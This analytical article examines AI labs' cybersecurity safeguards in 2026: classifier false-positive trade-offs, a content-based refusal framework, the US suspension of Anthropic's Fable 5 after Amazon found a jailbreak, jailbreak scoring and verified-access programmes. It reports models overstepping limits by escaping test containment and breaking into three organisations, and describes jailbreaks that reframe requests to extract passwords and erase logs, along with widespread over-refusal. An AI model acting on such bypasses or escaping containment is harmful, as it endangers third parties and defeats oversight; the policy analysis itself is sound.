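OpenAI's Preparedness Framework forbids releasing a model rated High before safeguards are in place, as Goldman (2026) explains in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*. Once OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, it had to either add restrictions or hold the model back. It also delayed full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

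OpenAI based the rating on three tests, covering difficult hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and complete attacks on simulated networks. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's threshold on all three. It completed 80% of the network scenarios, compared with about 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI warned that even strong results did not prove the model could attack a well-defended target, partly because nobody was defending the simulated networks. The model also solved none of the challenges in a separate test of multi-stage attacks by Irregular, a security company that tested it before release. Given this mixed evidence, OpenAI chose to restrict the model, accepting that it might be less dangerous than feared.

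The labs rarely mention competition when they explain these choices. OpenAI came closest in February, when it predicted that other providers would soon offer many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones. It used this prediction to argue for getting its own models to defenders early, though the prediction could also support looser rules for everyone. Anthropic asked in June for regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most capable models, which would also make it harder for a competitor to win customers by restricting less. Anthropic also acknowledged users' frustration and promised to reduce false positives. In these statements, neither lab cites the risk of losing customers as a reason for setting a safeguard at a particular level.

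### An illustrative calculation

A stricter classifier catches more malicious sessions but also blocks more harmless ones. In an example with invented numbers, 100 out of 1,000,000 security-related sessions are malicious, each from a different attacker. A lenient setting catches 90% of the malicious sessions and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. A strict setting catches 99% and wrongly blocks 5%.

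| | Lenient setting | Strict setting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers stopped | 90 | 99 | 9 |
| Harmless sessions blocked | 9,999 | 49,995 | 39,996 |
| Malicious share of all blocked sessions | 0.9% | 0.2% | |

The strict setting blocks about 4,444 more harmless sessions for each additional attacker it stops. Even under the lenient setting, more than 99% of blocked sessions are harmless because attackers are rare. A classifier that rarely makes mistakes can therefore still draw many complaints from honest users.

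Whether the strict setting is worthwhile depends on how much harm one attacker can do. If each mistaken block wastes $5 worth of a user's time, the setting is worthwhile only if each attacker it stops would have done more than about $22,000 of harm. If each block wastes an hour of an engineer's time, worth perhaps $50, the threshold rises to about $222,000. A gang that shuts down a hospital's computers could easily do more damage than that, while a teenager who defaces a hobby website would do much less.

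The average harm per attacker can depend on very rare cases. If one attacker in 1,000 would cause $100 million of damage and the others none, the average is $100,000. The strict setting is worthwhile if a block costs $5, but not if it costs $50. A lab that worries about disasters can therefore reasonably choose a setting that looks absurd to someone thinking about ordinary crime.

Other assumptions matter as well:

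- **More attackers:** With 1,000 malicious sessions instead of 100, the strict setting blocks only 444 more harmless sessions for each additional attacker.
- **Other sources of help:** If nine out of ten blocked attackers get the same help elsewhere, each block prevents only a tenth of the harm, and the harm needed to justify the strict setting rises tenfold.
- **Repeated attempts:** An attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of getting through the lenient setting at least once, but only about a 10% chance with the strict one. In practice the attempts would not be fully independent, and the lab might ban the account first.

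OpenAI has published test results for the monitor on GPT-5.3-Codex. On a set of difficult examples, the second-stage monitor caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have caught, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged belonged in the harmful or high-risk categories. For the model's answers, the figures were 88.8% and 24.1%, so about three in four flagged answers were less risky than the monitor rated them.

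OpenAI tested the monitor on borderline cases and jailbreaks that had bypassed an earlier version, so it may do much better or worse on ordinary traffic. The test also counts a flag on high-risk work as correct even if the user is an honest penetration tester. These figures therefore measure how well the monitor applies OpenAI's categories, not how many legitimate users it stops.

### Scoring a request by its content

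The calculation gives every harmless request the same weight, although some are much more valuable to defenders than others. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose a way to account for this. The team, most of whom worked at Irregular, asked security experts to write benign, dual-use and malicious requests. They then looked for pairs that their draft categories grouped together but a reasonable lab might treat differently, and ended up with five properties.

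One of their examples is a request to review the settings of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. The user wants a new configuration that makes it harder to forge addresses and email without slowing the system down too much. The experts scored the request as follows.

| Property | What it measures | Score for the DNS request |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none |
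| Offensive risk | The expected harm if the user meant to attack | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise that a correct answer demonstrates | Practitioner, with roughly 3 to 10 years of experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Significant |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users make such a request | Quite uncommon |

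A lab then chooses a policy that turns the scores into a decision. The strictest of three sample policies allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit, so it refuses the DNS request. The other two use all five properties and allow the request. Linder and colleagues say the strictest policy would certainly block many useful defensive requests, and they do not recommend any of the three.

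The framework ignores the user's stated purpose, which anyone can invent. The researchers asked three leading models to search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them and erase the activity logs. All three refused when the introduction to the request was openly malicious, but complied when the same instructions had a different introduction. Scoring the content would give both versions the same result.

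A lab that ignores stated purpose also loses useful evidence, because few honest users would claim malicious intent, even though attackers have every reason to claim good intentions. Anthropic's rule against any request with stated malicious intent makes use of this evidence. A lab could combine the two approaches by giving no weight to claims of good intent while still refusing anyone who says they plan to commit a crime.

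The framework also distinguishes requests that lists of attack techniques treat as identical. For example, a user might want a program to start automatically on a Windows computer or on a Cisco network device. Attackers do both to keep their access. Honest administrators often do this on Windows, and it takes little skill. On a Cisco device, it is less common, harder to do and harder to detect. The experts gave the Cisco request a higher risk score, and a lab could reasonably refuse it while allowing the Windows one.

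People can still disagree about the scores. The experts differed over how much skill it takes to extract data from a file that stores Windows account details. Linder and colleagues call the frequency scores highly subjective because experts rely on what they have seen at their own employers. They suggest using data from real traffic instead.

Small differences in scoring can change the decision. Suppose the developer with the faulty login page asks for her proof of concept, and the experts agree that it makes a meaningful contribution to an attack, has medium risk and requires a practitioner's skill. The middle policy would allow the script if they rated its defensive benefit significant and such requests quite common, but refuse it if they rated the benefit moderate and the requests quite uncommon. Anley might argue for the first pair of scores, and a lab worried about stolen passwords might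 prefer the second.

The framework also scores each request separately, so it can miss an attack split into small steps. Linder and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which individual requests could look minor but together supplied decisive parts of an attack. They recommend also checking a user's activity over time.

### Who pays, and who can check the trade

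The labs' reasoning is sound but incomplete, and it leaves them to decide how much other people should give up. Users who lose an afternoon have no say in the threshold, and neither do customers whose data stays exposed because a developer could not confirm a flaw. The calculation should include their losses too. If a blocked proof of concept leads to a data breach, the block costs far more than $5, and a few such cases could change the result, just as a few catastrophic attackers could.

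The labs also benefit from releasing a model early. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Anthropic's Opus models. The company could have waited until its classifiers made fewer mistakes, so some of the false positives resulted from its decision to release sooner. But waiting would have left everyone outside a small group without the model for longer. Anthropic did work on the problem before launch, moving staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the safeguards in the final month.

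Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the labs chose well. They would need to know how many security requests come from attackers, how many of those the safeguards stop, how many honest users the safeguards block, and how much harm a typical attacker could do. Anthropic's figure for blocks, fewer than 5% of Fable sessions, covers cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and it includes justified blocks. It is also a share of all sessions, so the many sessions that don't involve security lower the percentage.

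Several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 at launch because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. The rate can therefore be very high for a particular kind of work even when the average across all sessions is low.

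Labs have good reason to keep some details secret. OpenAI left information out of its public report because attackers might use it. But that risk comes mainly from details about what triggers a classifier. An attacker would learn little about how to word a request from the percentage of security sessions that a lab blocks, or the percentage of blocks that it later judges mistaken.

Mistaken blocks can also make attackers harder to catch. OpenAI lists this among the remaining risks of GPT-5.3-Codex because false positives give its reviewers more cases to examine and can delay the discovery of someone dangerous. In the illustrative example, a team that reviewed every blocked session would search 10,089 sessions to find 90 attackers under the lenient setting, and 50,094 sessions to find 99 under the strict one.

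## The US government's case: the safeguards were too weak

Users complained that Fable 5 blocked too much, but the US government objected that people could get past the blocks. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everybody. It brought Fable 5 back on 1 July with an extra classifier, which it says makes the model block more harmless programming than before.

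### From release to shutdown

A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government several times that it would release Fable on 9 June, and the government did not object, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). But the two sides already distrusted each other. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened export controls a couple of weeks earlier, because Anthropic had given Mythos access to a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic said the organisation was a global telecoms company and that Anthropic had withdrawn the organisation's access without any such threat.

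An executive order dated 2 June invited labs to show the government their strongest models before release. Participation is voluntary, but officials had made it clear to Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable's safeguards that week and found a way past them. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon told Anthropic, and Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities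 of all the leading models, including those from other labs.

A White House official told Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, that officials had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". According to an Anthropic source, the government called the company at about 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials and argued that the bypass was narrow. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access.

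The letter covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. US export rules can treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, even if the technology never leaves the United States.

### The administration's reasons

Most officials spoke anonymously, but David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller account under his own name. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. According to Sacks, a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. When he declined, the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks thought it inconsistent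 for Anthropic to keep the consumer version of Mythos online after lobbying for regulators to treat Mythos as a cyberweapon.

An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) gave a different reason, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might happen within weeks. Another official told Axios that the administration did not consider other labs' models a threat because they did not surpass the level Mythos had set.

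Officials also accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and a "lack of seriousness". Sources close to the company replied that the first call included no details of the problem and that Anthropic never refused to fix anything. But a week later President Trump said the company had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn't See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

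Albergotti (2026), citing a single unnamed source, reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that the White House also acted because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House hearing that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

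These reasons call for different remedies. A better classifier can close a gap in Fable's safeguards, but it can't strengthen government networks or stop a vetted organisation from leaking access to Mythos. Only the jailbreak argument concerns what Fable should refuse, and it is stronger than many of its critics acknowledged. Amazon had needed two days at most, so even if the flaws it found were trivial, officials could reasonably ask what a hostile state would find with more time. To answer that, they would have needed to know how far the technique worked beyond Amazon's examples.

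### What the government did not publish

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence. The government does not make such letters public, as Just Security explains. Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June, but the evidence behind the order is not known.

The letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. The letter cited a rule on technology that foreign military intelligence could use. That rule applies to users from particular countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered every foreign national. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out this mismatch and adds that the letter never identified which military uses the models made possible.

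Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask for the missing technical evaluations, the factual basis for the finding of risk, and the criteria for lifting the controls. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler later told Congress that the government makes its own assessments and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for them, but he described no findings. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review.

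### The reply from Anthropic and security researchers

Anthropic repeated Amazon's work with other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration of the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model. An attacker who wanted these results would not have needed to jailbreak Fable.

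The comparison covers only the results in Amazon's report, so it can't show what the same technique would have produced on harder targets, where a Mythos-class model is most likely to outdo the others. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it bases this on a comparison it ran itself.

Anthropic's position was also awkward. It called the disputed behaviour "routine defensive cybersecurity work", yet the list it published days later put exploit development in the high-risk category that Fable was meant to block. Anthropic was in effect dismissing Washington's concern about the exploit demonstration while treating similar requests from its customers as too risky to answer.

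Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the Amazon findings at Anthropic's request. She helped write the international standards for reporting vulnerabilities and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had seen Amazon's paper. She says the flaws in the test material were publicly known or deliberately planted, and that the researchers used ordinary defensive requests and several manual steps to produce scripts that test whether a patch works.

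Moussouris concludes that this was not a bypass. She also argues that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

The script that checks the developer's repair to her faulty login page would also let a thief into any copy of the product she had not yet repaired. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, those concerns were about proofs of concept. Moussouris describes scripts for testing patches. Both descriptions can fit the same code, so much of the disagreement is about whether a widely available model should write it.

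Other security professionals took her side. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had just over 40 signatures on the first weekend, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and eventually gathered nearly 150. The signatories included the chief executive of the security company Sophos and a co-founder of Veracode, which checks software for flaws.

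The letter makes three main points, as described in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*:

- Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with others that defenders use every day.
- Other commercial and open models can reproduce the reported results, and a comparable OpenAI product stayed on sale.
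- Fable's safeguards were already so sensitive that security workers joked about them on launch day.

Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues had not read the Amazon paper, so their letter is weak evidence about what Amazon found, though it is good evidence of how much defenders rely on these models. The letter is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's defence, which is that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and that Fable's safeguards hold those abilities back. If the signatories are right that Mythos-class models are not exceptional, both the controls and many of Anthropic's restrictions on Fable were unnecessary.

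### The settlement

According to press accounts during the talks, officials wanted guardrails nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls that standard unattainable, and Anthropic had said much the same when it launched Fable. The two sides had reached an impasse by 16 June.

Ten days later, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day.

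The two sides eventually settled on blocking the technique in Amazon's report, a much narrower goal than perfect safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give some information but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The new classifier flags programmers' harmless coding and debugging requests more often, though Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. Moussouris had predicted this side effect. When a bypass consists of requests that honest developers also make, a filter that blocks it will also block some of those developers' requests. Anthropic had already set a wide safety margin for Fable, and the classifier widened it further.

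CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not published an evaluation that outsiders could check this against. Their reported view of the original safeguards seems to weaken the department's case for suspending the model, though they may have been judging the whole system, while the order responded to one gap in it.

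Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. It opened a programme for everyone else to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* notes that the programme pays nothing but lets researchers publish their findings once they agree the timing with Anthropic. The article links the programme to the suspension, which gave the company a strong reason to show that it handled such reports well.

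### Scoring a jailbreak

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to judge whether the jailbreak was serious. Anthropic has since proposed one that scores a jailbreak on four criteria, and is developing it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts significantly |
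| Breadth | It works only for a narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

Amazon's finding would score low on the scale for capability gain if Anthropic's comparison is right, and probably low for ease of weaponisation, given the manual steps Moussouris describes. Discoverability is harder to judge because Amazon's researchers are specialists but needed only two days, and Fox Business reports that five other companies also found a workaround. Breadth would be the main point of dispute, because officials feared that the technique unlocked Mythos's full abilities, while Anthropic thought it reached only a few harmless tasks.

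A shared scale could spare users some mistaken blocks if it let labs leave minor jailbreaks unfixed. However, all four criteria measure what an attacker gains, not how much legitimate work a fix would block, so a jailbreak whose fix would affect few users could get the same score as one whose fix would disrupt thousands of programmers. The scale also doesn't bind the government, so an official who distrusts a lab could still reject the lab's scores.

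The idea has spread beyond Anthropic. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading AI labs, proposed rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026). The system resembles CVSS, the standard system for scoring the severity of ordinary software flaws.

### Why a regulator's complaint counts for more

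The shutdown came about nine hours after the government's first demand. By contrast, the customers who could not get Opus 4.7 to do anything in April complained individually on forums, and each could do little more than cancel a subscription.

The government did not need a secure legal position to get the model taken offline, because a court win against the order would have come months too late to prevent it. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Fortune that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because people who use a model over the internet never receive the model itself. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Anthropic had complied on the first evening because the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

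Anthropic also had unusually large sums at stake. It was valued at $965 billion and had filed to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, argues that open hostility from the administration or the continuing risk of another shutdown could obstruct the sale.

Regulators' complaints are also easier to prove than users' complaints. A researcher who finds a jailbreak can show an official exactly what the model produced. A developer whose request fails usually has only an error message, and the resulting harm, such as a flaw that stays unpatched for another week, may never be noticed. A lab that wants to avoid another shutdown therefore has good reason to fix any jailbreak that officials hear about, even if it considers the jailbreak harmless and the fix hurts users, as Anthropic did in June.

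Complaints about overblocking can help a lab under pressure from a regulator. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic called its safeguards "so strong that many users have complained that they are overly broad", using the complaints as evidence that the government had no reason to worry.

The open letter shows that security professionals can organise within days when the threat is large enough. But its signatories asked the government to restore access to Fable, and the settlement did that by making the safeguards stricter. Anthropic loosened some of the restrictions in September, so government pressure did not make them all permanent.

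### Pressure on the labs since July

The pressure also affected OpenAI, which limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after discussions with the administration. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the executive order. He did not say what a model must refuse, and a lab that has to guess what will satisfy officials can reduce its risk by blocking more.

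Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) raised the opposite concern in a letter to the administration on 3 August. They wrote that its unpredictable process could drive customers to Chinese models, especially if American labs were "overcorrecting" in response. They cited a company that OpenAI's models had broken into during a test. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models' refusals hindered its work. The senators asked for public standards that would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk, and a way for companies to appeal.

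European scrutiny has concerned a different failure, in how labs contain their models during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published in July, disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident nine days earlier. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies. Labs could improve containment without blocking any more of their customers' requests.

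## The case for checking the user's identity

The users who found Fable too strict and the officials who found it too weak were arguing over the rules for a model that anybody could use. Supporters of verified access argue that if a lab can't tell from the wording of a request what somebody intends, it should find out who is asking and relax its restrictions for people it has reason to trust. OpenAI started a programme on this principle in February 2026. Anthropic expanded its own in October, and Google has one for organisations.

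An identity check can give a lab facts that no classifier could get from a prompt. A penetration tester is far more likely than a thief to have an accreditation, a registered business and a public record of reporting flaws. Verification also attaches a name to the account, which should deter some people who would have tried an attack anonymously. Chris Anley of NCC Group complained that defenders need working exploits, and with verification a lab can give them to his testers without giving them to everyone.

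The illustrative calculation from the labs' case, with 100 malicious sessions in a million, shows how much identity checks could help. Suppose that verified users account for 200,000 of the sessions but only two of the malicious ones. If the lab moves verified users from the strict setting to the lenient one and keeps everyone else on the strict setting, it blocks about 8,000 fewer harmless sessions and stops 0.18 fewer attackers on average. That spares about 44,000 harmless sessions for each extra attacker who gets through, compared with 4,444 if the lab relaxes the setting for everybody. The advantage disappears if a verified attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, which is possible because verified users can get more dangerous help.

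A passport or an accreditation does not show that its holder has permission to attack the system named in a prompt. The labs mostly rely on the customer's word for that, which a dishonest tester could give falsely. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, the staff who test their own organisation's defences by attacking its systems, to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI makes customers accept a policy that forbids dual-use work without authorisation.

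### Anthropic: from Project Glasswing to three tiers

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's first access scheme for Mythos, had roughly 50 partners when *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (Nolan, 2026) reported its launch in April. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more in 15 countries, according to CyberScoop. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors.

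This was a reasonable way to use a short head start, since one fix to a widely used program can protect millions of people. But it left out almost every security team in the world. The Cyber Verification Program takes applications from anyone on a paid plan. Until October it had one access tier and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
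|---|---|---|---|
| What it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, attack detection, sorting and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, building offensive tools and exploits | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
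| Main evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of security or testing work | Also authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access does not allow |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand | None |

Anthropic's permanent bans, such as those on extortion and denial-of-service attacks, apply in every tier. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each application for Specialized Access. Running a power grid or a bank does not by itself qualify an organisation for that tier, and Anthropic expects most such operators to need only Defense Access.

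Anthropic's descriptions of the two lower tiers leave the line between them unclear. Defense Access covers the "validation" of vulnerabilities, while Red Team Access covers exploit development. The developer who wants a script to get past her own login page could need either one, because the script would confirm the flaw by exploiting it.

Users can still be blocked after approval. Anthropic warns that verified users may get refusals and classifier blocks on work their tier allows, while it tries to reduce false positives. Some blocks are administrative. On several products, an administrator must assign access to particular staff or projects after approval, and an organisation that exceeds its seat limit, towards which every administrator counts, loses access everywhere until it removes somebody.

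### OpenAI: from Trusted Access to Daybreak

OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began as a pilot alongside GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI offered an identity check for people who often did high-risk work, and an invitation-only route for security teams that needed more capable or more permissive models.

By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares them on a published flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular toolkit for building websites. The user asks for a proof-of-concept exploit. With ordinary access, the system flags the chat, or the model offers a harmless substitute such as a tool that checks which version is installed. With Trusted Access, GPT-5.5 writes the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on. When the user then asks to run the exploit against a live website, GPT-5.5 declines,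 and only GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the tool to do it.

At that stage OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Later versions are also more capable. The full GPT-5.5-Cyber, released in June, scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. CyberMaterial, a security newsletter, reported that about 30 partners had the updated model at first. In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber outperformed its general model, GPT-6 Astra, on most cyber tasks, even when Astra didn't refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). Users who fail the identity check are therefore now left with a model that is less capable as well as more likely to refuse.

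In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Blue is for defensive work such as incident response and checking patches, and Red is for penetration testing, exploit development and vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes a test of how often the models completed advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or bypassing a login:

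- **GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary access:** 1.5%
- **GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue:** 2.0%
- **GPT-5.5-Cyber with Red:** 57.3%
- **GPT-5.6-Cyber with Red:** 95.0%

Blue barely changed the result because it removes the separate filters, while GPT-5.6 Sol's training still leads it to decline. The test covers only the more dangerous security requests, so Blue may help much more with everyday defence. But users who prove their identity to get help with complex exploits will be disappointed. Even GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built for approved users, refused more than two-fifths of the requests, and OpenAI acknowledged that researchers had complained about this.

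Blue's benefits have also lagged behind OpenAI's releases. Verified individuals with Blue get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but OpenAI's newer general models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue users on the original Astra.

Access to Red has become harder to get. In August, OpenAI said both tiers were available to approved individuals. It now accepts applications for Red only from organisations, though it notes that some individuals may have access as exceptions. Users need further approval beyond Red to use GPT-6 Cyber.

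| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| What individuals can apply for | Defense Access, which includes Mythos | Blue, which excludes the specialist cyber models |
| Penetration testing and exploit development | Red Team Access | Red |
| Most restricted access | Specialized Access | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Work for clients | Separate approval for each service | Separate partner programme |
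| Account security for individuals | Multi-factor sign-in, with stricter rules from 15 December | A physical security key |
| Data storage | Required unless the organisation has an exemption | Customers must arrange zero data retention separately |
| Target review time | Two days or two weeks for the lower tiers | None given |

Anthropic's entry tier is the more permissive of the two, because individuals can use the company's strongest model with fewer restrictions. Both companies reserve the most dangerous work for organisations.

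### Google's Fairwind Program

Google has no access route for individuals. In July it limited a cybersecurity model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, to governments and trusted partners without publishing its selection criteria, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). In September, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program, a formal scheme with more than 650 partners. The program gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used technology.

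Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes background checks on each organisation's security history and ethical record. Partners may use the models for authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and malware analysis. Only their internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams may have access, and partners apply through their Google Cloud account team. Other Cloud customers can still use Google's public models with CodeMender, Google's tool for finding and repairing flaws.

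### A bug hunter applies

A bug hunter looks for flaws in companies' products and collects the bounties those companies offer for reporting them. Suppose one who works alone applies to Anthropic. She needs a paid plan, a physical identity document such as a passport, and a phone in case Anthropic asks for a live selfie. She describes her work, accepts the terms and can expect a decision in about two days.

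If Anthropic approves her, she can use Mythos to examine malware and confirm flaws. Her bounty research counts as internal use, so she doesn't need the extra approval that client work requires. But she has to buy usage credits to run Mythos if she's on the cheapest paid plan.

She gets stuck when she needs to develop a full exploit. Some companies pay more for a flaw if the hunter proves how much damage it could do, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, and individuals can't apply for it. She could register a company. A testing firm can qualify if it has, in its own name, a recent credit for a discovery in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. It would also have to attest that it does background checks, controls outgoing network traffic and uses managed devices. That is a lot of paperwork for a one-person business, and approval isn't guaranteed.

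At OpenAI, she has more to do before anyone looks at her identity. According to OpenAI, she must:

1. have an eligible paid plan,
2. register at least two secure ways to sign in, one of them a physical security key,
3. save her recovery keys and sign in again,
4. verify her identity, and
5. choose the hardware key she will use for Daybreak.

None of this guarantees approval. If OpenAI accepts her, she gets Blue, which she has to switch on before making a request. She may well get a proof of concept for a known flaw. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* suggests that customers test their access by asking for an exploit for the React flaw that the company used in May, though it says success is not guaranteed. Blue rarely unlocks advanced exploits, so she must look elsewhere for those.

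### A penetration-testing firm applies

Applying for Red Team Access is easier for a firm with a recognised testing accreditation, such as CREST, because Anthropic accepts it as evidence. The firm must also attest to its security controls and complete a business check, and can then expect to wait two weeks or longer. If it qualifies for Defense Access in the meantime, Anthropic grants that first. A small firm without any of the preferred evidence can still apply if it has been registered for a year and has at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide public information about its services and evidence of a recent job, such as a client reference.

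The firm then discovers that its approval covers only its own systems. Because its business is attacking other people's systems, it has to apply again for permission to use Claude in a service for customers. Each service needs its own application, signed off by a company officer, and Anthropic aims to answer in about a week. Under this second approval, the firm's staff operate the model and give customers only finished work that the staff have reviewed. Anthropic can remove the firm from the programme if it uses Claude for a client before it has this approval.

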